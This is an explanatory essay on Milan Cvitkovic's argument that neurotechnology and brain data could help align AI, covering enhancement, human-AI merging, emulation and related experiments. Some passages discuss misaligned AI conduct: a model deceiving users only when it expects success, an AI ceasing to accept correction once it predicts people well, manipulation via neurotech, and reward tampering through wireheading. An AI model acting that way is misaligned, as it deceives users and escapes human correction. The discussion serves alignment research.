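# Milan Cvitkovic on neurotechnology, human augmentation and AI alignment

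## Who is Milan Cvitkovic, and what does he propose?

Milan Cvitkovic is a neurotechnology entrepreneur who argues that people should use tools for measuring and altering the brain, among other methods, to make artificial intelligence safe. The Foresight Institute's profile *Milan Cvitkovic* lists him as cofounder of Integral Neurotechnologies, so he works in the field he wants others to fund.

The case concerns AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. A misaligned system pursues aims that people did not intend or would reject, and the more capable it is, the more harm it can do. Most alignment researchers focus on the AI. They change how it learns, look inside it for signs of trouble, or write rules for the companies that build it. Cvitkovic starts with the human brain. If an AI has to learn human values, and human brains produce those values,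 then better instruments for observing brains might give the AI better material to learn from.

### The three texts

Cvitkovic makes the case at greatest length in *Cause Area: Differential Neurotechnology Development*, a report he posted on 10 August 2022 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. AJ Kourabi, Sabrina Singh and Neiman Mathew helped with the research. Cvitkovic wrote the report to persuade a funder, and he submitted a shorter version to the Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest in which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy invited suggestions for new fields to support. The report follows the questions such grantmakers ask: how much is at stake, how little others are doing, and what money could achieve. AI safety is only one of the reasons he gives for supporting the field. He calculates from 2019 data that neurological and psychiatric disorders make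 up about 21% of the global burden of disease, and he also hopes neurotechnology will improve everyday wellbeing, reasoning and the study of consciousness.

In the same year he spoke in Lisbon at LabWeek22, an event run by the computing company Protocol Labs. The transcript, Protocol Labs' *The Transformative Power of Neurotechnology*, introduces the field to outsiders. He worried that they tended to picture it as a way to control a phone by thought. He compared neurotechnology with the web in 1990, when its builders believed in connecting people but could not point to one use that would justify the whole effort. He listed AI last among the uses of neurotechnology and said it was probably the most important.

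The essay *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* is addressed to people who already work on alignment. Cvitkovic published it on his own site, which has no comments section, so he linked to it from LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, to collect feedback. It most likely dates from 2023, because a commenter under the link mentions a proposal Jan Leike made in March 2023 and calls him the head of alignment at OpenAI, a job he left in May 2024.

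### What counts as neurotechnology

Cvitkovic defines neurotechnology as any tool that directly observes or alters the nervous system from outside. The EA Forum's topic page, *Neurotechnology*, gives the same definition. Besides electrodes, the term covers antidepressants, brain scanners, gene therapies, focused ultrasound and caffeine, which he called a "nanoscale neurotechnology" in Lisbon. He excludes exercise, television and virtual-reality glasses because they reach the brain only through the body or the ordinary senses. He also excludes meditation and hypnosis.

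Some of these tools only measure brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it only to within centimetres. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain without surgery, but those changes take half a second to a second, much slower than the electrical signals that cause them. To record from individual neurons, surgeons have to place arrays of tiny electrodes in the brain. Other tools alter brain activity. Transcranial magnetic stimulation induces currents in brain tissue from outside the head, and American regulators have approved it for depression. Ultrasound can do both, since one kind of pulse tracks blood volume, a sign of neural activity, and another changes how often neurons fire.

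A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. Some BCIs only read signals from the brain. In April 2021, for example, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, showed a macaque playing the video game Pong through an implant with 1,024 electrodes. Other BCIs also write, meaning they send signals into the brain. In the talk, Cvitkovic called "neurotechnology" and "BCI" nearly synonymous. But his written definition of neurotechnology includes drugs, and by that definition most neurotechnology in use today is medication. His funding figures leave drugs out.

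### Three ways a BCI might help with AI

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the pseudonymous writer niplav credits the philosopher Robert Long with sorting the ideas in this area into three categories: enhancement, merging and alignment aid. Long described these categories in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* in November 2021 and credited them to an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

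Enhancement means using a BCI to make people more capable, for example by adding a sense or supporting thought. It would help alignment indirectly, by making alignment researchers smarter. Merging means joining a human brain and an AI closely enough that they act as one system, which is Neuralink's stated long-term aim. Alignment aid means using brain recordings to improve the techniques by which an AI learns from people. Borg and Sandberg had described this category as learning human values more accurately. Long widened it because brain data could also help with methods in which a person judges an AI's work. A recording of the judge's reaction might carry much more information than a yes or a no.

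The three need different equipment. Long thought enhancement and merging would require both reading and writing, and probably breakthroughs in implant surgery and materials. He assumed that reading would be enough for alignment aid, perhaps even with existing head-worn scanners, though he admitted he did not know how detailed the recordings would have to be.

Cvitkovic emphasizes alignment aid most. In the part of *Cause Area* about AI, he first discusses collecting data on moral judgments and wellbeing. He then considers designing AI systems that copy some of the brain's workings, and training models on individual people's brain data so that they reproduce those people's judgments. He covers merging humans with AI in a few sentences, noting that most people expect human-AI hybrids to lose out to pure AI in the long run.

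He spends three short paragraphs on enhancement in that part of the report, and he hopes it will improve cooperation more than intelligence. He suggests that if someone built a reliable lie detector, the companies that control the hardware for advanced AI could sell only to customers who had used it to prove that they would not build certain dangerous systems. Elsewhere in the report he lists a dozen possible enhancements, from faster learning to better impulse control. In Lisbon he spoke with most feeling about helping people behave as they already wish they did, because he thinks nearly every threat to humanity's survival involves people acting in ways they regret or failing to coordinate. He does not offer much of a plan for keeping human intelligence level with AI.

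The essay also describes another way to help alignment. Researchers often ask whether an AI "believes" something or "deceives" its users, which are words for things human minds do. Cvitkovic argues that researchers must define such an operation before they can look for it in a machine, and that the best way to check a definition is to test it in people. Joseph Emerson developed this idea in *Discovering latent knowledge in the human brain part 1*, a proposal that credits Cvitkovic with many of its ideas. Emerson wanted to take a method that finds signs of truth and falsehood inside language models and test whether it also works on fMRI recordings of people.

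### Building the safer tools first

Cvitkovic recommends a policy of differential neurotechnology development, which means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing neurotechnologies before any others. It is adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older idea that people who cannot stop a technology may still be able to influence the order in which its parts arrive.

The order of development matters because the same ability can do good or harm. A device that lifts depression works on the systems that drive motivation, and a cruder or maliciously designed version could produce addiction. A reliable lie detector might help rival companies trust one another, but Cvitkovic would not want an authoritarian government to have one. He worries most about what he calls value shift, a change in what people care about that they never chose. Several treatments that increase empathy were in clinical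 trials when he wrote, and he could imagine one making a whole society dangerously tolerant of antisocial behaviour. He expects people to find such changes hard to resist when they are a side effect of something attractive, such as a device that raises its owner's earnings and slightly dulls their empathy. He thinks tools that sense brain activity without altering it would avoid most of the danger of a hostile AI using them to manipulate people, which is a reason to build them first.

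He also thought almost nobody was working on this. He estimated in 2022 that the world spent about $20 billion a year on neuroscience and about $4 billion on neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, excluding drugs. He gave a margin of error of 25% for the neuroscience figure and 50% for the neurotechnology figure, so spending on neurotechnology could have been anywhere from $2 billion to $6 billion.

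In his summary, Cvitkovic treats the $4 billion for neurotechnology as part of the $20 billion for neuroscience, but his own calculations don't quite support that. The $20 billion covers only funding from governments and non-profits. He estimates their share of the neurotechnology money at about $2 billion, based on the American BRAIN Initiative (around $400 million a year), a very uncertain figure for China and a generous estimate of $300 million for charities and institutes. The rest comes from private investors. Governments and non-profits therefore put about a tenth of their neuroscience money into new tools and most of the remainder into using existing ones.

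Cvitkovic based his claim of neglect on how much of this money has differential development as its stated goal. He found one clear case, Neuralink, which had raised $363 million in the six years since its founding. Open Philanthropy had given about $6 million to Ed Boyden's neurotechnology laboratory, apparently for other reasons. The Neurorights Foundation, the only organisation he knew of that worked mainly on the ethics of the field, had less than $50,000 a year. This test is strict, because a company that develops a better scanner for hospitals may do as much for his purpose as one that mentions AI in its mission. His survey is therefore good evidence that few people choose which neurotechnologies to build with differential development in mind, but much weaker evidence that the useful ones lack money. He conceded part of this and called for more research on how much existing funders,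 laws and companies contribute.

### What he asked funders to pay for

The cheapest item on his list was research, starting at under $100,000. He wanted forecasters to put dates and probabilities on specific milestones, such as when a BCI will carry information faster than typing and speech, or when a brain scanner will predict a person's yes-or-no moral judgments with more than 90% accuracy. He also wanted alignment researchers and neurotechnologists to plan experiments together, since almost no neurotechnologists worked on AI safety. He suggested a workshop, costing tens of thousands of dollars, on how to test the ideas of Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain's design implies for safe AI. Some broadly similar meetings have since taken place. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* records one, and in June 2024 Protocol Labs listed Cvitkovic among the participants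 in an event with a track on neurotechnology, BCIs and the simulation of whole brains.

Cvitkovic also asked for a patent pool, in which owners agree to license their inventions jointly. He wrote that a few large companies and university licensing offices had a reputation for stifling competition, and that large firms had sometimes bought smaller rivals' patents and shelved them. He said a pool would cost less than $100,000 to start, and advised starting one soon because it becomes hard to set up once a single company dominates the market.

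Shared infrastructure would cost more, from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. He included open-source software for BCIs, which would let the public see how the devices work, and a service to recruit volunteers for trials. Trials of tools that do not treat a disease need healthy volunteers, who are especially hard to find. He also suggested lobbying research agencies and regulators, partly to prevent a repeat of the war on drugs.

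The largest sums would go to building the technology directly, through start-ups or through focused research organisations, which are temporary non-profit teams with a single engineering goal. He wrote that three such teams were ready and needed tens of millions of dollars over about five years. Only potential funders could see their proposals, so other readers of the report could not judge its most expensive recommendation.

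### How strong is the claim?

Cvitkovic told the Lisbon audience that neurotechnology was "tied for the most important thing" civilisation should be working on, and that its medical promise alone would justify making it a priority. He was far more cautious about its role in AI safety, calling it "not a silver bullet by any means" but one part of a broader portfolio of work. He did not expect it to matter within five years, and he did not want anyone to cut back on language model safety, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI) or governance.

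Cvitkovic argues for including neurotechnology in the portfolio partly because it would take little talent from existing AI safety work. It needs neurobiologists and medical-device engineers, few of whom would otherwise work on AI safety. But the two would still compete for donors' money. niplav had raised this concern a year earlier, proposing that any new approach to alignment should have to look more promising than interpretability, and doubting that BCIs did. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued BCI research for alignment perhaps 1.5 times as highly as before, but still doubted that it met this standard. Cvitkovic offers no comparable estimate, and at the end of *Cause Area* he lists as an open question how to estimate the cost-effectiveness of his proposals.

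The essay's title makes a stronger claim than this by calling neurotechnology "critical". A portfolio can do without any one of its parts, but to justify "critical", Cvitkovic would have to show that alignment is likely to fail without better access to the brain, and neither the report nor the talk contains that argument. The essay's point about definitions comes closer, since it implies that researchers cannot say whether an AI deceives anyone until they know what deception is in a person. In a comment under *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*, one reader sympathised with this point but doubted that studying the brain was necessary. The reader suggested that engineers could define deception by what a model does, find the internal operations that lead to it and change them, without learning whether a human liar's brain does anything similar.

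## Why does he think alignment needs better measurements of the brain?

Cvitkovic evidently organized *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* into numbered propositions with reasons under each, since a reader's comment cites "Proposition 1 Reason 2". The forum page does not include the propositions or reasons, and commenters discuss only that one reason, the claim that researchers should test definitions of mental operations in people. He explained his reasoning more generally in the Lisbon talk and in *Cause Area*.

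### From brains to better tools

Cvitkovic starts from the claim that human values come from the brain. In the Protocol Labs transcript he calls the brain "empirically the ultimate arbiter of morality", and he invites anyone who disagrees to consider whether their own brain helped them form that opinion. Introspection and language give people some access to what happens in the brain. But he says people have used both for a few thousand years to try to specify their moral judgments, and have produced nothing that looks suitable for aligning AI. He thinks neuroscience might do better, and that a lack of tools is the main thing holding it back.

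Cvitkovic's case depends on the claim that brains hold information about values that people do not reveal in what they say and do. It is hard to dispute that brains produce values, but that alone does little to show that alignment needs better brain measurements. Brains also produce every opinion about arithmetic, and people can check a sum without a brain scan.

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Maël Donoso of the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies expresses a similar claim in symbols. B(t) is a person's brain activity over time, A(t) is the person's observable actions, and B*(t) is what instruments record of the brain activity. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A(t) is a projection of B(t). Today's language models learn mostly from A(t): the text people write and the ratings they give. Brain recordings can add information only if B*(t) captures parts of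 B(t) that A(t) doesn't reflect. Donoso offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. The notation also shows why Cvitkovic cares so much about instruments. B(t) surely holds more than A(t), but a blurred recording may capture very little of the difference.

The failure of introspection and language that he describes could also be explained by people's values being inconsistent or indefinite. He partly concedes this in *Cause Area*, where he writes that "human values" may not be a well-defined concept, and that values may belong to a collection of minds and contradict what individuals in it want. In that case, better instruments would measure the inconsistency and vagueness more precisely, but the measurements wouldn't show how an AI should resolve them.

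Commenters also questioned whether tools are the main bottleneck. One reader of *Cause Area*, who was cynical about current brain imaging, expected more from computational and algorithmic work than from devices that probe the brain. Cvitkovic replied that computational neuroscience will eventually be useful, but only to the extent that people can measure and manipulate the brain well.

A commenter on the essay had hoped since about 2010 that neuroscience would lead to "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The commenter had expected researchers to use neuroscience to draft a set of human-friendly values before anyone came close to human-level AI. Instead, alignment researchers proposed leaving the problem to simulated people or to a superintelligent AI. The commenter was glad to see Cvitkovic return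 to the neglected approach, but thought it required "theories and insights, not just experiment and data". Cvitkovic appears to have replied, "Agree!" If theory is also lacking, better tools may still be necessary, but they won't be enough.

### Recording moral judgments

Several proposals for safe AI depend on people judging what an AI does, usually in words or votes. Cvitkovic wants neuroimaging to detect moral intuitions, doubts and judgments whether or not the person expresses them. He imagines someone wearing a sensor through an ordinary day, with smart glasses recording the situation behind each reaction. This would yield far more judgments than a questionnaire, and they would concern real events. People who explain a judgment may be rationalising it, and recalling a memory can alter the memory. He hopes neuroimaging could separate the judgment from these processes and so produce cleaner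 data.

In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, Robert Long worked out how AI training might use such data, drawing on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. One option is to train a model to imitate both a person's words and some of their recorded brain activity. A model that imitates words alone may produce the right sentences using quite inhuman concepts, and the recordings might push it towards human ones. Another option is to keep the words as the target and supply the recordings as extra input. Hubinger thought this option a little tricky because machine learning does not usually work that way.

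Brain data could also make a judge's feedback more detailed. One commenter on Long's post imagined a device that scores a single reaction on 15 scales, including approval, disgust and amusement, which nobody can do by introspection. The commenter warned that some of the relevant regions lie deep in the brain, where they are hard to record.

Hubinger suggested estimating the benefit by comparing how much meaningful information, excluding noise, a person produces in 30 minutes with a BCI and by typing. Long left the question open. He also noted that researchers could collect cheaper signals, such as facial expression, pupil size, heart rate and the skin's electrical activity. The safety researchers he spoke to knew of no work using these signals, partly because there was so much left to try with language. That weakens the case for brain recordings a little, because one would expect alignment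 researchers who were short of data on human reactions to have tried a camera first.

A bigger problem is that brain recordings are unlabelled. Before a device can detect disapproval, researchers need examples in which they already know that a person disapproves, and they mostly know because the person told them. Long called this "grounding" the signals, and he was unsure whether the result would be much better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10. The problem is worse for Cvitkovic's hope of cleaner data, because if rationalisation distorts what people report, a decoder trained on their reports will learn the distortion too. Researchers might get round this by training the decoder on questions where people have no motive to fool themselves and using it on questions where they do. But they would have to show that the signal means the same thing in both cases, which again requires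 a theory of how the brain makes judgments.

More data could even make some AI systems less safe. Another commenter on Long's post gave the example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what a person wants from what the person does. Such an AI accepts correction because it is uncertain about what the person wants, and it loses that reason once it can predict the person accurately. The commenter concluded that brain data would help only alongside a learning scheme in which more information reliably leads to better outcomes.

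### Measuring wellbeing

Cvitkovic proposes wellbeing as a second kind of data, because many moral systems aim to increase it and because people remember and predict their own wellbeing badly. In his example from health statistics, one large set of estimates implies that people consider moderate depression two to four times as bad as living with a limp. People who have had both depression and mobility problems say that depression is ten times as bad. An AI that relied on the first figure would badly underrate depression. But the second figure also came from asking people, so the example supports choosing respondents carefully at least as much as measuring their brains.

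He suggests that accurately measured wellbeing could be part of the objective an AI maximises, as long as its designers avoid wireheading and Goodharting. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's pleasure or motivation systems directly, usually in a harmful way. Goodharting means optimising for a measure so hard that it stops tracking what people wanted. If an AI were told to raise a reading from the brain, tampering with the brain might be the easiest way to do it.

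In Lisbon he added that researchers would first have to work out what wellbeing is at the neurological level. Until they do, they can only check a brain measure against people's reports of how they feel, and he wanted the measure because those reports are unreliable.

### Copying the brain, and comparing it with an AI

Cvitkovic thinks the human brain may be the nearest existing thing to a powerful goal-seeking system with human values. A perfect copy, or whole brain emulation, would share at least one person's values by definition. He suspects that a rougher copy might still be safer than other AI. Engineers could imitate how the brain learns or copy only its safer behaviours. He speculates, for example, that separate circuits might control exploration and self-preservation, so an AI could have the first without the second. This assumes that each behaviour stays safe without the others.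 People explore carefully partly because they want to survive, so an AI that explored with no concern for itself might be reckless.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues examine these ideas at length in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They cite Cvitkovic's essay among the white papers, blog posts and short talks whose proposals they want to make more rigorous. They assess eight approaches, from simulating whole brains to using neuroscience methods to look inside AI systems. They ask which part of safety each would improve: coping with unfamiliar conditions, doing what the designers meant, or letting people check that the system works. They expect training on brain data to help with the first two.

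They reject copying people wholesale, because people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Even a copy of an admirable person could go wrong if it missed some physical detail or had different experiences, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. They would rather copy selected strengths, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate and understand other minds.

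This is close to Cvitkovic's idea of keeping the safer parts, but that requires knowing which parts are safer and how they work. According to an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, many of the relevant abilities are poorly understood, including how people balance competing rewards and how they simulate other minds to cooperate. The article calls for neuroscience on a much larger scale, which fits Cvitkovic's view that the field needs better tools. The same knowledge could also help people build more powerful AI sooner, a risk he acknowledges.

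He suggests using brain measurements to test AI systems as well. Researchers would put the same complex moral question to a person and an AI, then compare the AI's computations with detailed images of the person's brain activity. If the two reached the same answer in a similar way, that would be better evidence of shared values than matching answers alone, since a model can give an approved answer for a bad reason. But the comparison requires what he calls "human interpretability", an understanding of how a brain's activity produces a moral judgment. Without it, researchers could find that the AI's computations and the brain activity are correlated without knowing what either represents.

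### The example of deception

Lying is an example of what Cvitkovic's demand for tested definitions would involve. Suppose a language model gives a false answer to a question it answers correctly in other contexts. A person who did this would be lying if they did not believe the answer they gave, perhaps in order to mislead. Researchers who followed Cvitkovic's approach would work out what happens in people's brains when they lie, then look for the same operations in the model.

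Emerson, the reader who doubted that this was necessary, also proposed the fMRI study of truth and falsehood. He pointed out that the false answer could arise in two ways. The model might believe one thing and assert another, as a human liar does. Or the context might have led it to play a character who gets such questions wrong, in which case it may have no beliefs or intentions at all. A definition tested on human liars would cover the first case but not the second, although the user gets a false answer either way.

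He suggested instead a behavioural definition that counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so it could cover both cases. He was unsure how much his own argument convinced him, but he found it hard to see why the definition had to come from human cognition if the aim was only to stop the behaviour.

His alternative works best for observable deception. If a model is honest in every test and deceives only when it expects to succeed, researchers have no bad behaviour to trace and would need to recognise the internal signs of deception in advance. A definition tested in people might help with that. But researchers could also train one model to deceive, study what changes inside it and look for the same signs in others, without a brain scanner. The human experiments also have a role-playing problem, since volunteers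 in studies of lying often lie on the experimenter's instructions. Tests on people could still be a useful check on a definition, but Emerson's objection makes it hard to call them critical.

### What happened when researchers used brain data

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), Karpov, Cho and colleagues ran a comparison close to the one Cvitkovic had suggested. They used existing fMRI recordings of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral or immoral each action was. They divided the brain into 1,024 regions and measured how well a language model's internal activity predicted activity in those regions, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. Then they trained models on the recordings, on a standard set of moral questions called ETHICS, or on both, to see whether the models would become more like the brain or better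 at the questions.

They did 450 training runs and found no reliable benefit from the brain data. After training on both sources, their largest model's score for similarity to the brain rose from 0.271 to 0.273, while RoBERTa-large's fell from 0.173 to 0.156. On ordinary test questions, RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% correct with brain data in its training and 79.0% without, but the largest model did worse with brain data, at 52.9% against 64.1%. The models also did no better in the brain regions of interest than in visual areas, which the team had included as a control.

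The models were tiny by today's standards, with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the team blamed the results on having too little data about moral reasoning. Even the best public brain recordings are small. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses two of the largest fMRI datasets, measured by data per person. In one, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* at two words a second while the scanner took an image every two seconds, so each image covered four words. Each person read for about 40 minutes, which produced 1,211 images. The study found that similarity to the brain helps a model's command of language, which is separate from its values.

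Cvitkovic would probably not see the null result as evidence against his prediction. In the discussion under *Cause Area*, he agreed that fMRI and EEG were unlikely to be among the tools most worth supporting, and he had left them out of his recommendations. He hoped for much better tools, such as ultrasound imaging, whose prototypes he said had ten times the sensitivity, spatial resolution and temporal resolution of fMRI. The null result therefore doesn't refute his prediction, but no experiment has yet supported it for moral judgments, where it matters most.

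Researchers have had more success with narrower skills. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) trained six models on fMRI recordings of people watching the sitcom *Friends*, focusing on the superior temporal sulcus, a brain region involved in interpreting other people's behaviour. These models predicted activity in that region significantly better than models trained on the show without the brain data. They also detected sarcasm in video clips significantly better, even after the researchers removed every clip from *Friends*. The improvement did not carry over to a second dataset with a markedly different setting.

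The researchers call a model's similarity to the brain "brain alignment", but a model can become more like a brain without becoming more inclined to do what people want. Sensitivity to sarcasm might equally help an AI understand its instructions or manipulate people.

Other teams use brain signals as feedback, which is closer to what Long had in mind. Several use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull to track blood oxygen near the brain's surface. As a first step, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) used fNIRS recordings to classify how well a software agent was performing. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) used such signals in a robot's training to adjust its rewards, its estimates of how good each action was and the priority it gave to past experiences. This lets people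 guide the robot without speaking or moving, although those who can do either could express the same judgment that way.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system in which an AI generates a picture and the user looks at it while wearing an EEG headset. Software estimates from the recording how likely it is that the user is satisfied. If the estimate passes a threshold, the process stops. Otherwise a second model rewrites the prompt and the AI generates another picture. The system may well save people the trouble of asking for another picture, but it leaves the AI's aims unchanged because nothing in the loop retrains the model. Long hoped for a signal much richer than a yes or a no, but the model that rewrites the prompt receives only the original request, the latest prompt and the rejected picture, not the brain reading.

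## Could enhanced people, people merged with AI, or emulated brains keep AI in check?

Enhancement, merging and emulation would change whoever oversees the AI, while better data on human values would change the AI itself. People might think and cooperate better, join their brains to an AI, or run copies of themselves on a computer.

### Enhancement and coordination

Most of the enhancements Cvitkovic describes are improvements to everyday thinking. In the Protocol Labs transcript, he imagines someone weighing a job offer. Their phone warns them that their brain activity shows status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and brings up a note they wrote the last time it happened. He also imagines blocking distracting thoughts for 30 minutes, learning faster, remembering 15 new names at once, and becoming more patient before lunch with a boring uncle. *Cause Area* also describes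 a device that would identify which memories a belief rests on.

None of this would let a person match an AI that reads thousands of pages a minute. Cvitkovic expects the benefit to come from cooperation. He writes that even if most developers build safe AI, one developer who builds unsafe AI could cause a disaster. Companies and governments therefore need ways to trust their rivals' promises, and to keep their own even when they would gain by breaking them.

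His main example is a lie detector test that makers of advanced AI hardware could require their customers to take. The detector would have to be extremely accurate, because one defector is enough to defeat the scheme. Suppose ten buyers plan to break their promise and the detector catches each liar 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 99% accuracy, it is still about 10%.

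Even a perfect detector would leave other gaps. It could establish that a chief executive means to keep a promise today, but the executive may later change their mind or be replaced by someone who never made the promise. Sellers would have to keep testing everyone able to redirect the chips for as long as the chips worked. Cvitkovic mentions stricter methods, such as neurotechnology that monitors or modifies behaviour. He admits these may sound draconian but says they don't require coercion. That is hard to accept if refusing a brain scan means losing access to the chips, or losing one's job at a company that needs them.

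One reader of *Cause Area* ranked the benefits differently. The commenter suspected that gains in wisdom and intelligence came first, because people need to become smart enough to get past the coming threats to humanity's survival, but thought better benevolence or coordination might be great too. Cvitkovic replied that he would love to see more work on the question, especially on how people might "operationalize wisdom".

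He was right to single out wisdom, since intelligence alone could help either side. A drug or implant that made alignment researchers more productive would do the same for people racing to build more powerful systems, and they might have more money to buy it. Cvitkovic lists as an open question whether enhancement would reduce or increase the risks to humanity. He compares enhancement with the internet, which seemed likely to improve society's reasoning but, some people argue, has made it worse.

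### Neuralink's case for merging

Neuralink has a more ambitious long-term aim, which Ashlee Vance, a journalist who has followed the company since 2018, describes in *The Merge*. Silicon Valley uses "the merge" to mean the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, and Musk expects it to happen. Cvitkovic counts AI safety among the company's explicit motives.

The argument for merging with AI as a safety measure starts with the speed of communication. According to a report by the investment firm Social Capital, the brain takes in about a billion bits per second but can act on and express only about ten, which the firm compares to having fibre-optic internet and replying through a 1990s dial-up modem. The firm says people need an upgrade as the world races towards more capable AI. On this view, a person with a fast enough connection could direct an AI as easily as their own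 thoughts, while a person with a keyboard would fall further behind.

Musk also measures progress in bits per second. After Neuralink's second implant, in 2024, he predicted "vastly exceeding the world record by orders of magnitude" in the coming years, as Popular Science reported in *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. The company's first product, Telepathy, has a more modest purpose. In a live update that July, Neuralink (2024) introduced it as a way to control a computer or phone "just by thinking".

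### What the implant could do by late 2026

Neuralink said on 25 November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants and had US Food and Drug Administration approval to start a pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The trial is open to people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman (2026) explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. It records brain activity related to intended movements, and software turns that activity into commands. It does not restore movement or natural speech.

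Participants have used Neuralink's implant to control computers, phones and robotic arms. *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* (Morales, 2026) describes a man who used to play video games with a stick in his mouth. He now plays *Grand Theft Auto VI* by imagining finger taps and hand slides, which software maps to the buttons of a console controller. These are large gains for people who cannot use their hands, but they are still a long way from merging people with AI. Vance writes that the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the device lets him move a cursor.

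The best rate Neuralink has announced for cursor control is 11.32 bits per second, which Antipov (2026) reported in *Рекорд мозга* in October. The company says able-bodied people use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several participants had already passed that range by January. In a 2017 Stanford study, the fastest participant reached 3.7 bits per second. The best rate has roughly tripled in nine years, which is good progress but far short of an improvement by orders of magnitude.

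Researchers usually calculate such a rate from a task in which the user clicks on a highlighted square in a grid:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t

N is the number of squares, C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong clicks, and t is the time in seconds. In a grid of 1,000 squares, each correct click counts for about 10 bits, so 11.32 bits per second means slightly more than one accurate click a second. Precise aim raises the score. If the same user picked letters on a screen at that pace, they would write about 14 words a minute.

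Comparisons with typing and speech depend on how one measures information. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. By that measure, an expert typing 120 words a minute produces about 10 bits per second, and someone typing 40 words a minute produces a little over 3. Speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 12, though Coupé and colleagues (2019), who compared 17 languages, estimated about 39. Neuralink's best cursor rate is therefore close to an expert typist's and either slightly or far below speech, depending on the estimate, but a bit of cursor movement is not equivalent to a bit of language. Implants compare less well when measured in words per minute. The fastest user of an academic implant that decodes attempted finger movements typed 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people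 who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. On these figures, a BCI that beats typing and speech, the milestone Cvitkovic wanted forecasters to date, still seems some way off.

Better hardware may raise the limit. A rival company, Paradromics (2026), measured averages of about 202 and 230 bits per second in two sheep. But those recordings captured the animals' responses to sounds, so the rates measure how much an implant can pick up about the sounds an animal hears, not how fast someone could use it to send messages.

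### Would a faster connection help?

The ten bits per second may be a limit on thinking. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, whose work Paradromics describes on its website, distinguish an "outer brain" that handles large volumes of sensory and motor signals from an "inner brain" that reduces them to the few bits a person acts on. People can consciously process only about one thing at a time. If the inner brain sets the limit, a faster implant will mostly be idle while its owner decides what to do. The similar rates for hands and implants fit this explanation but don't prove it, because both come from tasks in which a person has to find a target and choose when to click.

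An implant might get round the limit by reading the outer brain. Paradromics puts the rate needed to coordinate the body's joints at 465 bits per second, so a fast connection could be very useful for controlling a robotic body. But someone supervising an AI has to understand a plan, notice what is wrong with it and decide whether to stop it, and the eyes can already take in information about the plan faster than anyone can think about it.

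Cvitkovic says it is not entirely clear what a merged system would look like. In one possibility he raises, circuits in a living human brain would make key decisions or choose goals, and the AI would do the rest. Neuralink's present implant sits in the motor cortex, so it picks up what movement a person intends after they have decided to make it. For this design, engineers would need to identify the circuits that form goals and gain access to them.

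Most people expect human-AI hybrids to lose to pure AI in the long run, because the human part of a hybrid doesn't get faster when someone buys more chips. Removing that part would make the system faster, so a competitive market would tend to remove the part that made it safe. Hybrids could keep their place only if laws required them or customers insisted on them.

Cvitkovic thinks hybrids may still be useful early on, if small differences at the start of a takeoff have large effects later. His example is an AI that learns by imitating one person's values. If such a system shaped its more powerful successors, it could matter a lot whether a human brain had been choosing its goals during the first months. This is the best argument for merging as a safety measure, and it requires much less than Musk's vision, since a single hybrid in the right laboratory might be enough. But it would also require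 a great deal of trust in the person whose brain is connected.

The Foresight Institute invites proposals for secure BCIs that would help people keep meaningful control of advanced AI as the gap in intelligence grows. It also wants to fund "lo-fi" brain emulations, which would imitate how people think without copying the brain's full structure.

### Is an emulation aligned "by definition"?

Cvitkovic claims that a whole brain emulation would by definition share one person's values, but only "in the limit of perfect mimicry". Engineers would have to work with imperfect copies.

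Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation less strictly, as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. They treat faithfulness as a separate matter of degree, so an emulation can still be a poor likeness of the brain. The definition also doesn't guarantee that an emulation shares anyone's values.

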